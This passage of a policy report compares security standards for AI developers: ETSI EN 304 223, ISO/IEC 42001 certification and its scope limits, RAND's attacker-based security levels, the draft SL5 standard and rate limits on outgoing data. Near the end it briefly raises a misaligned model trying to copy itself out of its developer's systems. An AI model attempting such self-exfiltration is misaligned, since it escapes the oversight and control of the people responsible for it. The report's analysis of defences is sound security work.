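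- **5.2.3-3 (shall):** Developers and operators "re-run evaluations on released models" that they intend to use, so the original developer's test results are not enough.
- **5.2.4-2 (shall):** Developers document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The reason given is that any discovery of poisoned data will probably come "after training (if at all)". A further provision recommends recording the web address and time of collection, which helps because a page may have been harmless a day earlier.
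- **5.2.4-3 (should):** Developers keep a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Editing one sentence there can alter a product as much as a software release, without anyone touching the code.
- **5.4.1-2 (should):** Developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing.

NIST's profile, SP 800-218A, has counterparts to several of ETSI's requirements, including recording where data came from and testing after changes. ETSI has also mapped its requirements to NIST's Cyber AI Profile and to Singapore's guidelines, which suggests that the two approaches differ less in content than in the arguments their supporters make. ETSI adds the most on what happens after release, which SP 800-218A largely leaves out. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, warn users before updating a model, and securely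 delete the relevant data when they retire one.

A short list also has gaps. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document the origin of publicly available data only. The developer in the earlier example licensed its dataset, so only a general duty to keep an audit trail of datasets and a recommendation to record their sources would apply. NIST's profile is clearer because its task on tracking origins covers all training data, but the profile is only guidance.

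The baseline is also less separate than the argument for it implies. The UK government told readers to treat its Code as an "addendum" to its code for ordinary software. ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers to follow "secure software supply chain processes" without explaining what those are. A buyer whose contract requires only EN 304 223 therefore still relies on the supplier to have a sound software-security programme.

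### The implementation guide and the missing assessment method

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, May 2025) helps organisations apply the provisions. ETSI wrote it for the earlier technical specification, whose provisions are nearly the same. For each provision, the guide describes the threat, suggests measures and lists further reading. It applies the measures to four cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detector, a company that develops a large multimodal model and sells access to it, and a small organisation developing a language model that anyone can download.

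The guide contains no requirements, and ETSI says its examples are only some of the ways to meet a provision. The guide does not cover how to verify that an organisation conforms. It also excludes the misuse of models, although some of its measures may reduce misuse.

ETSI's EN 304 223 leaves verification to a separate document, TS 104 216, which it cites as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a January 2026 article by the British trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 as still "in development". A May 2026 ETSI article on the standard mentioned the implementation guide but no assessment document.

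In January 2026, a different ETSI committee published an assessment method, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*, the method is meant to support compliance with the AI Act, particularly for systems that change over time. It addresses the problem that a test result may not hold after the next update, but it doesn't settle what would count as meeting any particular provision of EN 304 223.

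ETSI has filled this kind of gap before. Its baseline for internet-connected consumer devices, EN 303 645, targets elementary weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes a companion specification that gives manufacturers and others a method for assessing devices against it. Australia has since based binding rules on the device standard, and those rules took effect on 4 March 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. EN 304 223 could also become the basis for a law, but that would be hard until there is an agreed way to check compliance.

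### A frontier developer facing a state attacker

ETSI EN 304 223 mentions model weights once, in provision 5.2.1-4.2, which requires developers to put "proportionate protections in place" where weights "could be confidential". Other provisions also help protect a frontier model's weights from theft by a foreign intelligence service, including those on access control, separate development environments, least privilege and recovery plans. But the standard does not cover encrypting the weights, screening the staff who handle them or limiting how fast data can leave the network. It recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

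Provision 5.1.3-1.3 may even weaken security, because it has system operators weigh the cost of each control and the company's risk tolerance, among other factors, when choosing controls. A frontier developer that serves its own model is a system operator. If a thief used the stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the company need not consider them when setting its risk tolerance. It could decide in good faith that defending against a state would cost too much, and an assessor would have little basis in the text for objecting.

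The testing requirement also comes late for this purpose, because it applies only to models that a developer releases to operators or end-users. Employees count as end-users, so it probably covers a model that staff use internally. It doesn't clearly cover a checkpoint that nobody uses yet, even though a thief would want that too. The duty to protect confidential weights isn't limited to released models.

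Some provisions are specific enough that it is clear whether a developer has met them, such as the requirements to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and to release cryptographic hashes of the model components it shares. Others are very hard to fail because they use words such as "proportionate" and "appropriate", or require security updates only "where possible".

At least one requirement is nearly impossible to meet if read literally. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which no developer of a general language model could currently demonstrate for prompt injection. ETSI concedes in a later provision that "a higher level of risk will remain" despite controls. Assessors would have to decide how much resistance is enough, and they could easily disagree.

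### The reply on proportionality

ETSI replies that a baseline for everyone has to be proportionate. Its guide is meant for charities, local authorities and independent developers as well as large enterprises. Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025) reported beforehand that the guide would serve small and medium-sized firms in particular. If ETSI required all these organisations and developers to defend against a foreign intelligence service, most would ignore the standard.

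The guide therefore matches the effort to the organisation. A large company with a chatbot should review its training material at least once a year, while a small one can keep a log of important developments and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously for a high-risk system to annually for a low-risk one.

Because protection must be proportionate, the same wording can also be read as requiring very strong security for the weights of a model that a state would go to great lengths to steal. On this reading, a frontier developer with only average security fails 5.2.1-4.2, even if it meets every other provision.

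This defends the baseline well for small organisations. For frontier developers, the defence works only if somebody can say what proportionate protection would be, and the guide's examples do little to define it. The closest of its four cases to a frontier developer is a company that develops a large multimodal model, but the entry for that company on tailoring security training to each role reads "Similar approach to the Chatbot App example."

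ETSI can put stricter requirements in companion documents. ETSI (2026) has promised a report on generative AI with more prescriptive specifications where necessary, but its announced subjects are mainly deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that run AI, is closer to what a frontier developer needs. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that TS 104 033 prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine. The specification also covers isolation between customers who share AI chips, decryption tied to particular hardware, and secure boot, which helps ensure that nobody has altered the system's software.

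A tester can check whether a remote root login works, so a platform can plainly fail this requirement. But the specification, TS 104 033, covers the platform, which often belongs to a cloud company, and it was finished months after the baseline standard, EN 304 223. The baseline only recommends that developers' cloud contracts support the standard's own, more general infrastructure requirements. A frontier developer could therefore conform to EN 304 223 while training its model on a platform that doesn't meet TS 104 033.

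## The case for certifying the organisation, and the role of ISO/IEC

ETSI's baseline requires "proportionate" protection for confidential weights and largely leaves each developer to judge what is proportionate. Supporters of management-system certification accept that the company has to make this judgement, but they want an independent auditor to check how it does so, for instance whether a named manager is accountable for the decision and whether the company revisits it when its models change.

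The best argument for certifying the organisation is that AI products change too quickly to certify. A developer may alter a model, its system prompt or its tools every week, so a product certificate could soon describe a version that nobody uses. The company's procedure for testing and approving changes lasts longer, so an auditor who examines it this year also learns something about next year's releases. A procedure can also deal with risks that the standard's writers did not foresee, because the company has to keep reassessing its risks, whereas a fixed list of safeguards stays the same until a committee revises it.

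A system of certifiers also already exists, and trade partners are used to it. ISO reports having 170 national standards bodies as members, and the IEC says its standards and conformity assessment underpin international trade in electrical goods (ISO, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). Accreditation bodies in many countries have agreed to accept one another's approvals of management-system certifiers, so a Japanese customer can rely on a certificate from an American certifier. A developer that sells in fifty countries could show the same certificate in all of them. NIST's AI profiles and ETSI's baseline do not yet have a comparable certification network.

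### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, explains in *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* that clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements that auditors check. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot and is training its successor. To earn a certificate, it would go through the following steps:

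1. Set the scope. The company identifies the laws, customers and other outside pressures that affect its AI work. It then determines the scope of its own management system, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP notes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024). The developer could include everything it does, or include the chatbot and leave out the cluster that is training the successor.
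2. Adopt an AI policy. Senior managers approve a written policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities. An auditor can then ask who has the authority to stop a release.
3. Assess the risks. The company decides what level of risk it will accept, then identifies its risks and rates them by likelihood and consequence. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to have criteria for acceptable risk but does not set them.
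4. Assess the impact on other people. The company considers what each AI system could do to individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. If the chatbot could help someone plan a cyberattack, that belongs here even if the company itself would lose nothing.
5. Choose controls. The company selects measures to reduce its risks and compares them with a reference list in Annex A. According to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, the annex has 38 controls under nine objectives, and a company may exclude a control if it justifies this in a Statement of Applicability. This document records which controls the company applies and why. The largest group, with nine controls, covers the life cycle of an AI system, as The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* shows. Others cover data, suppliers and information for users. None is specifically about protecting model weights.
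6. Check the results. As under ISO/IEC 27001, this means monitoring, internal audits and a review by senior managers.
7. Correct faults. The company fixes whatever fell short, looks for the cause and changes its procedures so that the fault does not recur.

The last step requires the developer to address the cause of a failure. If it released an update without running a safety test that its own procedure required, it would have to find out why the release went ahead, not just run the test a week late. Perhaps the test took three days and the sales team had promised the update for Monday. The developer would then need to change the schedule or give the testers the power to delay a release, and the auditor could check at the next visit whether the change had worked.

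### What each certificate would catch at a frontier developer

Because ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with 27001, a company certified to 27001 can reuse its procedures for internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, expects such a company to add an AI management system "with minimal effort". This is plausible for the paperwork but less so for the impact assessment, which has no real counterpart in 27001.

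Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The 93 controls in the standard's annex include access rights, logging and physical security. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company also considers how its AI systems affect people when the systems work as intended. The table gives the likely result of an audit in six situations.

| Situation at the developer | Audit against 27001 | Audit against 42001 |
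|---|---|---|
| Former contractors still have accounts that can reach checkpoints | Likely to catch it, because auditors sample access rights | Unlikely to catch it |
| Nobody knows where part of the training data came from | May miss it | Likely to catch it, because the annex includes a control on data provenance |
| Nobody considered how criminals could misuse a new model | Outside the subject | Likely to catch it, through the impact assessment |
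| Managers knew about a dangerous ability and accepted the risk | Outside the subject | Probably no fault, if they followed the company's own criteria |
| A foreign intelligence service could defeat the protection around the weights | Probably no fault, if the company assessed the risk and operates the controls it chose | Probably no fault, for the same reason |
| The training cluster is outside the certificate's scope | Not examined | Not examined |

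Outside auditors would therefore have checked a developer with both certificates for many ordinary failures. But neither audit would establish whether the protection around the model's weights is strong enough to stop a particular attacker, or whether the model is too dangerous to release.

Pötsch also argues that ISO's standards do not clearly define where information-security management ends and AI management begins. At a frontier developer, the security team and the AI team might each assume that the other checks training data for poisoning. Both management systems could look complete on paper, but an auditor who examined them together would be more likely to notice the gap.

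### How certification works

ISO and IEC write the standards but do not certify anyone. In Anthropic's case, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, a compliance firm, and Schellman certified Anthropic.

The first audit has two stages. The auditors review the company's documents and readiness, then return to interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the documents. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a fuller one before renewal. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued Google a 27001 certificate that runs until May 2027, three years after the previous cycle ended, subject to surveillance audits.

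All certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds rules for those that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The British standards body BSI says in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that these rules are needed because this is a new certification market, so auditors need specific competence. BSI has an interest in this market because it sells certification itself.

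The final draft of 42006, which ISO (2025) circulated in January 2025, contains three main kinds of additional rule:

- A certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may point out an opportunity to improve but not recommend a specific solution.
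- The audit team must know about AI methods, the relevant law, and the client's business and products. One person need not know everything, because the certifier can assemble a team whose members cover the requirements between them.
- The certifier must have insurance or a similar arrangement in proportion to the client's turnover. This covers damage from failures to comply with 42001 during certification, not harm from the client's products.

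The draft also has rules on audit time, which depends on how many people work on the AI life cycle and on other factors. Counting staff makes sense for most companies, since more staff means more interviews and records. It fits frontier AI less well, because a team of a few hundred people can produce a model that a foreign state would want to steal.

The draft's rules on competence have a similar limit. Its examples of technical fields are broad, such as computer vision and natural language processing, and it has no separate category for frontier models. An auditor might know a lot about language models but have no experience defending a training cluster against spies. A careful certifier would hire an outside expert, which the draft permits.

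Several well-known 42001 certificates are also older than 42006. Google, Amazon and Anthropic all announced theirs between November 2024 and January 2025, when certifiers had only the general standard and unfinished drafts to work from. Those audits may still have been sound, but later surveillance audits can apply the new rules, so it is worth checking the date of the latest audit as well as the certificate.

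### Which frontier developers hold 42001 certificates

The companies' own pages vary in how much they disclose about scope:

- Google: Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, announced the certification in December 2024. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* now gives the scope as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- Anthropic: Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for "our AI management system" without specifying which products or activities that includes. On a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, Anthropic lists certification to both 42001 and 27001. A public register entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), states no scope either. Anthropic offers the certificate itself through its Trust Center.
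- Microsoft: Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft has also obtained certification for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for building on Microsoft's and other companies' models.
- Amazon: AWS, its cloud division, names Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, and three narrower services, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.
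- OpenAI: OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a list from July 2026, does not include 42001. For enterprise products it covers SOC 2, 27001 and the privacy standard 27701, and six of the eight products have all three. A certificate could exist without appearing there, but OpenAI does not advertise one on that page.
- xAI: xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites 42001 as a standard the company refers to, which is different from certification. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026), the entry for Grok is a security questionnaire with yes-or-no answers.

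Where these pages give a scope, they list products and services, and none mentions a training cluster, a research network or an unreleased model. The full scope statements may cover more, and an auditor of a chatbot might well examine how the company developed the model behind it. But a customer who reads only the announcements cannot tell whether a certificate covers the systems from which the newest weights could be stolen.

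When a cloud company's certified service offers another developer's model, the certificate covers how the cloud company manages the service. It gives little information about how the other developer trained the model or protects its own copies of the weights. Microsoft similarly tells customers that they can use its Copilot certificate in their own compliance work, but still have to engage an assessor for their own organisation.

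### The guidance standards

A company can satisfy 42001 with a shallow risk assessment if the auditor does not know what a thorough one should contain. ISO and IEC have therefore published guidance on the difficult steps. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts their general advice on risk management to AI. It describes sources of risk that a conventional checklist might miss, such as poor training data or a system that acts with little human supervision. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains when to do an impact assessment, whom to involve, and how to record intended uses, foreseeable misuse and the people affected.

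The developer in the example might use ISO/IEC 23894 to recognise that its next model could be good at finding software vulnerabilities, and to rate the risk to the business. It would use ISO/IEC 42005 to consider hospitals and other outsiders that an attacker might target with the model. Both documents are guidance, and neither sets a level of danger at which the developer must withhold the model.

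The newest guidance standard deals directly with security. ISO (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work. It describes security threats specific to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, counts at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. Besides poisoning, prompt injection and model theft, they include:

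- Evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that make the model give a wrong result, such as a malicious file that an AI scanner classifies as harmless.
- Membership inference and model inversion, which reveal information about the training data. An attacker might learn whether a particular patient's record was in it, or reconstruct part of the record.
- Output injection, in which the model's answer carries something harmful, such as malicious code, into the program that receives it.

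One annex maps the attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets they threaten. Others cover federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data, and AI versions of conventional attacks.

Because 27090 is also guidance, no certifier can issue a certificate for it, but it can still affect an audit indirectly. If a developer's risk assessment under 27001 or 42001 omits poisoning, an auditor can ask why the developer left out a threat that ISO has described in detail. The developer may have a good reason, but can no longer easily claim that the threat is obscure.

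ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. For frontier developers, the neglect of insiders matters more than the neglect of accidents, because an employee who can already load the weights does not need to break in. The standard covers attacks on AI systems but not the use of AI systems to attack others.

### A draft standard for testing generative AI

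None of these documents gives developers a common method for testing a generative model. One company may report that its model refused 98% of harmful requests and another 95%, but the figures are hard to compare if the companies used different requests and judged the answers differently.

Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 to deal with this. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), it would standardise benchmarking, which measures a model on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The aim is to make results easier to reproduce and compare across organisations and countries. The proposal builds on testing tools that Singapore's media and technology regulator had already developed.

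The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI considered the draft, then still a proposal, at its April 2026 meeting in Singapore. IDM notes that international standards usually go through several years of review and voting before publication.

If 42119-8 succeeds, it would strengthen the case for certifying organisations, because an auditor could check whether a developer had tested its model by a recognised method. But a shared method would not set a minimum result, so two developers could run the same tests, get very different results and both release their models, each within its own criteria for acceptable risk.

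### A working process and a level of security

Certifiers are careful about what their certificates mean. EY CertifyPoint stated on a Google certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 that the document was "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", citing the limits of an assessment based on samples. The wording partly protects EY from lawsuits, but it is also accurate. The auditors looked at some of the records and found that the management system met the standard, but they did not test Google's security by attempting a theft.

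Critics of certification object that many readers think the certificate means more than this. Suppose one frontier developer keeps its weights on an isolated network that a handful of people can reach, and another keeps them in an ordinary cloud account open to 600 researchers. Both may earn a 42001 certificate if they have assessed the risk, recorded a decision and reviewed it on schedule. Google Cloud acknowledges that 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls", although it presents this alongside the benefits of a framework and checklist.

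Auditors found no non-conformities in Microsoft 365 Copilot's 2026 audit and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026). That could reflect excellent management, an undemanding audit or a standard that a large company with experienced compliance staff can meet fairly easily, and the result alone does not show which.

The problem is worse because the company chooses what the certification covers. Some companies disclose the limits. ServiceNow, which sells business software, says in a footnote that its certification is "limited to" the management system supporting its own AI services. A frontier developer could limit its certification to its chatbot and truthfully advertise a 42001 certificate even though no auditor had examined its training cluster.

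Defenders reply that this is a reason to read certificates carefully. A buyer can ask for the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability, see what the company left out, and refuse to sign until the company widens the scope. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, for example, lists a Statement of Applicability among its documents. These checks work for a bank with a security department and a large contract to offer, but they do much less for the public, who have no contract with the developer and would suffer if somebody stole a dangerous model.

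They can also point to the introduction to 42006, which explains that a scheme for certifying AI products can use a 42001 certificate as part of its evidence and so avoid testing the same thing twice. The scheme would then supply the specific requirements that 42001 lacks, though for a frontier model somebody would first have to write them.

Pötsch's proposal for Germany shows how that might be done. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes a detailed catalogue, IT-Grundschutz, whose modules make a 27001-compatible management system much more concrete. Pötsch would add four modules, on AI governance, data, models and platforms, and a national standard based on 42001. An auditor could then check named safeguards as well as the process for choosing them. But Pötsch designed the modules around common uses of AI, mostly from the perspective of organisations that use it, so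 they would need considerable additions for a company defending frontier weights.

This reply is convincing about certification in general. A certifier can audit a company against specific safeguards, and a company that corrects its mistakes will probably maintain those safeguards better than one that doesn't. But accepting the reply means accepting the critics' point about 42001 itself, because the assurance about the level of security would come from the added requirements. Anyone writing those requirements for a frontier developer would have to decide which attackers the model weights should be safe from.

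## The case for setting security by the strength of the attacker

Supporters of attacker-based security think a standard for frontier models should first specify which attackers the developer has to keep out. The developer would then put in whatever measures are needed to do so, and would no longer decide what counts as "proportionate" protection based on its own tolerance for risk.

The main argument for setting security by the strength of the attacker is that nobody can recall stolen weights. A developer cannot switch off a copy of its model on someone else's computers the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. The thief can keep the copy for years and pass it on to others. Improving security after the theft protects only later models.

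Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights can generate a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) for less than half a cent. These figures are old, but the gap between them explains why weights are worth stealing.

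General frameworks let each company decide how much security is enough. RAND considers this reasonable when a company is mainly risking its own money, but a problem when the company's security affects wider society.

### How RAND built its five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The study covers only the theft or imitation of weights, so it leaves out data poisoning, most prompt injection and misuse by ordinary customers.

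The researchers considered the attackers first and then worked out the safeguards. They sorted hostile operations into five categories by their resources, from hobbyists' attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, having a spy apply for a job, and seizing the building by military force.

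The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned a safeguard to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1, then adjusted the lists in further rounds of discussion. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker categories but feasible for at least one of the stronger two, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook routes that a state might use.

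| Level | What it should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; approval by several people for sensitive operations |
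| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; key hardware with mathematically proven designs |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND is less confident about stopping stronger attackers. It defines systems at the first four levels as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

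Most levels draw partly on general standards. SL2 includes compliance with the SSDF, and SL3 includes NIST's controls for government contractors. SL4 adds the US government's requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret material. A developer that fully complies with the SSDF has therefore met only one of the many requirements of SL2, the level meant to stop a moderately determined professional.

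A single security level can hide weaknesses. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for a gap in another, so if a developer has excellent software security but has forgotten about one backup of the weights, the weights are still easy to steal.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are therefore least certain for the attackers that matter most to a frontier developer. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

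### From RAND's levels to standards for SL3 and SL5

SL3 does not seem to have its own detailed standard yet, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets it as a minimum. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based this template for a developer's safety policy mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that adopts the template's wording promises to meet "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with stronger protection for riskier models, but still has to work out which controls will meet those goals.

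Some of the material for an SL3 standard already exists. RAND's SL3 list includes the requirements for the most sensitive level of the Department of War's contractor programme. The standard would still need parts specific to AI, such as interfaces that let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them.

SL5 has received more attention. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. Its first draft, version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026. The web edition, updated in June, lists 43 controls in 10 families (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

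Thiergart and colleagues chose to make the standard an overlay on SP 800-53 for much the same reasons that supporters of extension give. An overlay can also specify what the original control leaves open. For example, NIST's control on access vestibules, which are double-doored entrances, lets each organisation decide where to install them. The standard requires them at every entrance and exit of a protected zone.

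Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker that is a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. It can spend years and up to $1 billion on the theft, and can use access the state has built up over decades. Its targets include the weights of "covered models" (those the developer decides need SL5), research, training data and model outputs. They also want to prevent tampering and disruption, which RAND's study left aside.

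The standard is intended mainly for a company whose models do most of its AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it might accept a network with no outside connections. A company that wants to offer the same model to the public would find the standard much harder to accept, because outsiders can't reach anything on the protected network.

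Thiergart and colleagues organise the design into five streams:

- Network: The developer does its work on an isolated network. Inside this are weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the systems that handle weights directly. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Physical: Buildings follow American intelligence rules for rooms that hold secret material. Shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, which a spy can sometimes read from outside. At least two authorised people must be present in a protected zone at all times.
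- Machine: AI chips decrypt the weights only inside the chip and can refuse access to the computer they are attached to. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement because some of their protections depend on the computer's main processor.
- Personnel: Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at the top level go through interviews and intensive monitoring, and accept restrictions on what they can do after they leave.
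- Supply chain: The developer inspects hardware for tampering and holds all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening.

The supply-chain stream would have covered the altered dataset from the earlier example, but it may not have caught the 300 bad answers. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening does not work against sophisticated attackers, but they still require it, along with investment in research on better methods.

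The first version covers only measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, so it leaves out quick changes such as tightening a password policy. Electromagnetic shielding is harder to add once a data centre is finished, and a chip's security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. According to the MATS research programme's mentor page, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

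The draft also leaves some large questions open. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a state attacker. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* adds many narrower problems, such as how to screen foreign staff and how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. Under the current draft, a developer's own security chief would approve its buildings, and the task force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. The draft has no measures specifically for a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, though many of its defences against spies would help.

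### What a limit on outgoing data gains and costs

The enclave's speed limit comes under SC-7(10), the SP 800-53 control on preventing exfiltration. Unlike NIST's outline for predictive AI, Thiergart and colleagues' overlay also applies this control to training and requires the limit to be in hardware. The two overlays start from identical text but differ because they are meant to stop different attackers.

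The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the link. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 2 million megabytes (MB), an attacker could copy them over a link that carries 100 MB a second in about 5.6 hours. At 1 MB a second, it would take about 23 days.

However, a thief may not need the full file. Storing each weight with less precision can shrink a model to about a quarter of its size, often with only a modest loss of quality. The table includes a copy compressed this way and the amount of ordinary text each link could carry at four bytes per token.

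| Outbound limit | Full copy (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) | Capacity for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 25 million tokens a second |
| 1 MB a second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
| 0.01 MB a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 2,500 tokens a second |

A major advantage of the limit is that it works even if nobody notices the attack. An intruder who controlled every computer in the enclave still could not send data faster than the hardware allows. The intruder would also have to share the link with legitimate traffic. If using more than a tenth of the link's capacity would look suspicious, avoiding notice would lengthen the theft from 23 days to more than seven months.

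A limit of 1 MB a second is not enough by itself, however, against the attacker in the SL5 standard. That attacker can keep an operation going for years and so can wait the 23 days the theft would take. The limit mainly gives the defenders time to spot the theft, which helps only if they are watching for it. At 0.01 MB a second, the limit itself provides most of the protection, because the model would probably be out of date before the thief had all of it.

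But a lower limit also restricts the company's own work. If the company runs 1,000 copies of its model as automated researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second, their combined output of 50,000 tokens a second fits easily through a 1 MB link but is 20 times too much for the slowest link in the table. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out. With the first option, anyone who wants to check the reasoning would have to do so inside the enclave.

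Researchers who study a model's internals would have a harder time. If a full record of the model's internal activity takes 2 MB for each token, a 1 MB/s link would take two seconds to send the record of one token. They would therefore have to analyse the data inside the enclave, where the standard prohibits interactive coding. Someone who now tries ten small changes in an afternoon would need to get each one tested and signed before running it.

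Training one model across several sites may become impossible. Each enclave has to be in a single facility with no direct network link to another, so large files have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates by disk each day, but call the idea speculative.

Some of RAND's experts had thought this kind of limit extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others had thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The figures in the table suggest that both sides could be right, but about different limits. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer choose the number, and they warn that the method works only when the model is much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out.

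It also doesn't protect ideas that people can remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques developers use to build better models. Such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival with enough chips could use a stolen technique to train its own model without access to the weights.

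Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for insights to leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. They mainly recommend dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the top levels, a developer might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would probably disrupt daily work more than securing the weights would. A company can choose a lower security level for insights than for weights, but the SL5 attacker would presumably then target the insights.

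### What the developers promise

Frontier developers commit to securing model weights in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers. In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model passed certain capability thresholds.

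Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied one set of these safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 was meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company or about ten other groups with similar resources. That is closer to RAND's SL3 than to its SL4, although the two scales do not match exactly.

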